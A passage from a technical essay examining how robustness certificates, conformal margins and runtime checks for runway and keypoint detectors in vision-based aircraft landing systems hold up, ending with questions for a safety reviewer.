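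The guarantee applies to images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, not to every small change to one of those images. Suppose a slight loss of contrast moves the predicted box's left edge 30 pixels into the runway. If the calibration data included no such images, the margins don't reflect this error, and a 12-pixel margin fails every time. The guarantee is also an average, so the failures could all come from approaches at dusk. The word "robust" in the paper's title refers to overlap combined with full coverage, and the experiments include no perturbation sets.

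An engineer could combine a verification result with conformal margins. If a verifier proves that, for all but a share $\beta$ of images, no allowed change moves any edge of the predicted box by more than $e$ pixels from its position on the clean image, the engineer can add $e$ to each conformal margin. The enlarged box then contains the object in at least a share $1 - \alpha - \beta$ of images, whichever allowed change occurs, because the conformal margin covers the error on the clean image and $e$ covers what the change adds.

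### From the verified images to the rest

The share β has to come from a sample, because nobody can verify every image a camera will record. Brückner and colleagues certified their larger YOLOv3 on all 50 sampled images at a brightness change of 0.1. The zero-failure test, applied to images instead of noisy copies, gives 95% confidence that at most $1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, or 5.8%, of such images would fail. One failure among the 50 would have raised the limit to 9.1%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 images without a failure, or about 16 hours of computing at this model's 191 seconds per image.

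"Such images" are LARD images that the detector already handles correctly. The calculation also assumes that the frames were drawn independently, but frames from the same approach resemble each other. If the 50 frames came from five approaches and each approach succeeded or failed as a whole, the sample would contain five independent results, and the limit would be 45%. The 40 runway images that Cohen and colleagues verified all show one airport in clear weather, so they can't support a figure for another airport or for rain.

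The 5.8% is useful as an upper limit on the share of frames that need some other protection. It is not a failure rate, because an image without a certificate causes a failure only if a harmful change occurs.

One such protection is a check during flight. The landing pipeline in Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025), *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, estimates how uncertain each runway point is and rejects faulty outputs with a method adapted from satellite navigation. Satellite navigation receivers compare redundant signals and discard a position when the signals are inconsistent. Runway points can also be redundant because the runway's shape is known. The check needs no certificate, but it can miss an error that shifts all the points consistently.

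### Two stages with separate certificates

Cohen and colleagues ask how much noise a complete landing system tolerates when one network draws a box around the runway and a second finds the runway's corners inside that box. They use their own proofs for the box stage. For the corner stage, they use figures from *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), in which Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a Boeing network that locates 16 keypoints, such as the runway's corners and the ends of its markings. The table gives the largest input change at which every image in each study was still certified.

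| Change | Box stage | Keypoint stage | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Cohen and colleagues take the smaller figure as the limit for the whole system, and call this combination naive.

The noise figure for the keypoint stage is only about a 400,000th of one brightness level, partly because Kouvaros and colleagues tried only three noise levels. They proved all 20 images robust at $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-8}$. At $10^{-3}$ they found counterexamples for eight and ran out of time on the other twelve. The true limit could be anywhere between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$. Their property is also very strict, because it allows no keypoint to move even one pixel from its position on the clean image. But one pixel of the network's 112 × 112 input corresponds to about 36 columns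 of the original photograph, so even a one-pixel shift could matter to the position estimate.

A deeper problem with taking the minimum is that the second stage's certificate covers only tiny changes to the pixel values of one input image. If noise moves the box, the second stage receives a different crop. Neighbouring pixels can differ by 0.5 where a white runway marking meets dark asphalt, so shifting the crop by one pixel can change some of its values by 50 million times the certified noise. If the software interpolates between pixels, even a shift of a millionth of a pixel can change them by 50 times the certified noise.

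The box stage's certificate doesn't rule out such shifts, because it guarantees only an IoU of at least 0.5. A crop that contains half of the runway and two of its four corners can meet that bound. The two proofs can be combined only if the second stage has been verified on everything the first stage may output.

There are at least two ways to achieve this, both starting from proved edge ranges. The software could extend the crop outwards to the next multiple of 32 pixels. If no edge's range crosses a multiple of 32, the crop stays in the same place, only the noise changes, and the smaller figure is correct. Alternatively, the engineer could verify the second network on every possible crop. If each edge can move by up to 3 whole pixels either way, there are $7^4 = 2{,}401$ crops to verify, which is a large but finite job.

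The share of images certified in both stages can be lower than the share certified in either stage alone. In another row of their comparison, Cohen and colleagues give 0.006 as the brightness change at which 80% of images keep their certificates in both stages. The box stage certified 86% of images at that change, and the keypoint stage certified 80% at a larger one. If the failures fall on different images, as few as 66% could have both certificates. The overlap can't be checked, because one study used synthetic images of Reykjavík and the other used Boeing's own data. The comparison also combines proofs about two systems that were never connected, since the Boeing network takes the whole photograph, shrunk to its input size, rather than a crop.

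### Checking the position itself

A landing system needs an accurate position, so another approach is to work backwards from the position error it can tolerate. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* for a camera that locates a parked aircraft from 23 keypoints. They calculated how sensitive the position is to each keypoint, set a maximum error for each one, and verified the keypoints separately.

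Separate error limits for each keypoint are stricter than necessary. Suppose a system computes its distance from the runway's width in pixels, and the width may be wrong by at most 4 pixels. Separate limits can then allow each of the two corners an error of only 2 pixels. A change that moves both corners 3 pixels to the right fails this check, even though it leaves the width unchanged. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) instead verify all keypoints together, using a solver to check whether any output within the proved bounds breaks the joint limit.

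Their perturbation sets contain blends of a clean image with copies into which they pasted objects such as people and vehicles. With one object pasted beside the aircraft, and a tolerance of 10° in rotation and 4 to 20 m in position, they certified 199 of 200 images, compared with 95 for the older method, which uses separate limits. At half that tolerance, they certified 196 of 198 images and the older method certified none. At a tenth of the original tolerance, they certified only 10 of 97 images, although random testing found no failure on 86 of the 97.

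The proof is sound for the keypoints, but the step from keypoints to position uses a linear approximation whose error the method does not bound. The blends also include half-transparent vehicles, which no camera records, but omit images of the same vehicle moved one metre to the left. The system has no bounding-box stage, so the problem of the moving crop remains unsolved.

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) test a landing system from input image to computed position. Their YOLOv8-Pose network outputs boxes and runway corners together, the software keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from that candidate's corners. They search for the combination of camera roll and contrast that causes the largest position error, and count an error above 1,000 m as a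 failure. This limit is generous, though the median error on unchanged images was already about 200 m.

The search pushed the median error past 1,000 m within two seconds per image, using roll of up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. A gradient attack levelled off at around 500 m and did worse than random sampling in the tests that combined roll and contrast. A roll range of about 15° either way was enough to make the chain fail on 90% of images taken within 2,600 m of the runway.

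The search divides the range of roll and contrast into rectangles and concentrates on the most promising ones. It postpones the others and may return to them later, so their safety remains unproved. Theau and Ducoffe nevertheless describe these regions as safe, and report that the search eliminates over 80% of the range within ten rounds. The theory behind the search also assumes that the same candidate ranks highest throughout, but the error can jump when another candidate overtakes it.

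### What certificates leave open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They write mainly about classifiers and make four points. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every input. A certificate also doesn't show that the input is genuine, because an image that an attacker has already altered can be certified too. It covers only one way of measuring changes, so an attacker can use another. Finally, publishing certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search.

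The first objection applies fully to any detector property that uses the clean output as its reference, since a stable ghost would pass. It applies less to a proof that uses ground truth, because that proof includes correctness on the image. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that academic papers usually assume the ground truth is known, but a system in operation does not have it. The first two objections therefore apply to limits that a smoothed detector computes during flight, but mostly not to proofs on labelled images before deployment.

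The third point holds in both settings. Chiang and colleagues' smoothing certificate has an L2 radius of 0.36. When every pixel varies, this allows changes similar to those under a pixel-noise limit of 0.0004, even though the number is much larger. Neither certificate covers a one-degree turn of the camera.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical use, and point out that a proof ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. They also cite evidence that more robust perception can make a whole system provably safer. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but expect people to read "certified" as "safe" and neglect other protections.

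Both positions are compatible with using certificates in a safety case. If a detector misses a runway when the image brightens by one level, it has a defect, and a counterexample is enough to show it. Passing the check shows only that the detector meets a minimal requirement. The danger is that the wording overstates this result, so a safety argument should state the images, the changes and the property each time it uses the word "certified".

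### Questions for a reviewer

Writing an argument formally helps expose missing premises. Cheng and colleagues gave a theorem prover two premises: that enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian label in the training images, and that whatever holds for all training images also holds on the road. The second premise is far stronger than anyone could justify, yet the two together still did not prove that enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian on the road. That conclusion followed only after they added the premise that each label contains the whole pedestrian. They warn that a common rule for combining evidence would have given the conclusion 100% confidence without this added premise.

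An argument built on a certified detector has more steps than theirs, and a reviewer can test them by asking:

- Does the property concern the box that the next component actually receives, after NMS and with the deployed thresholds?
- Is the reference a ground-truth box, and does that box contain the whole object?
- Is the result a proof, a PAC guarantee or an attack that found nothing, and does it apply to the exact network that will run?
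- Which real disturbances fall inside the perturbation set, measured in brightness levels or degrees?
- How many independent images did the engineers verify, how did they choose them, and what share of all images does the result cover?
- What enlargement or buffer turns the certified overlap into coverage, and how much needless braking does it cause?
- Has each later stage been verified for everything the stage before it may output?
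- What protects the system on images that have no certificate?
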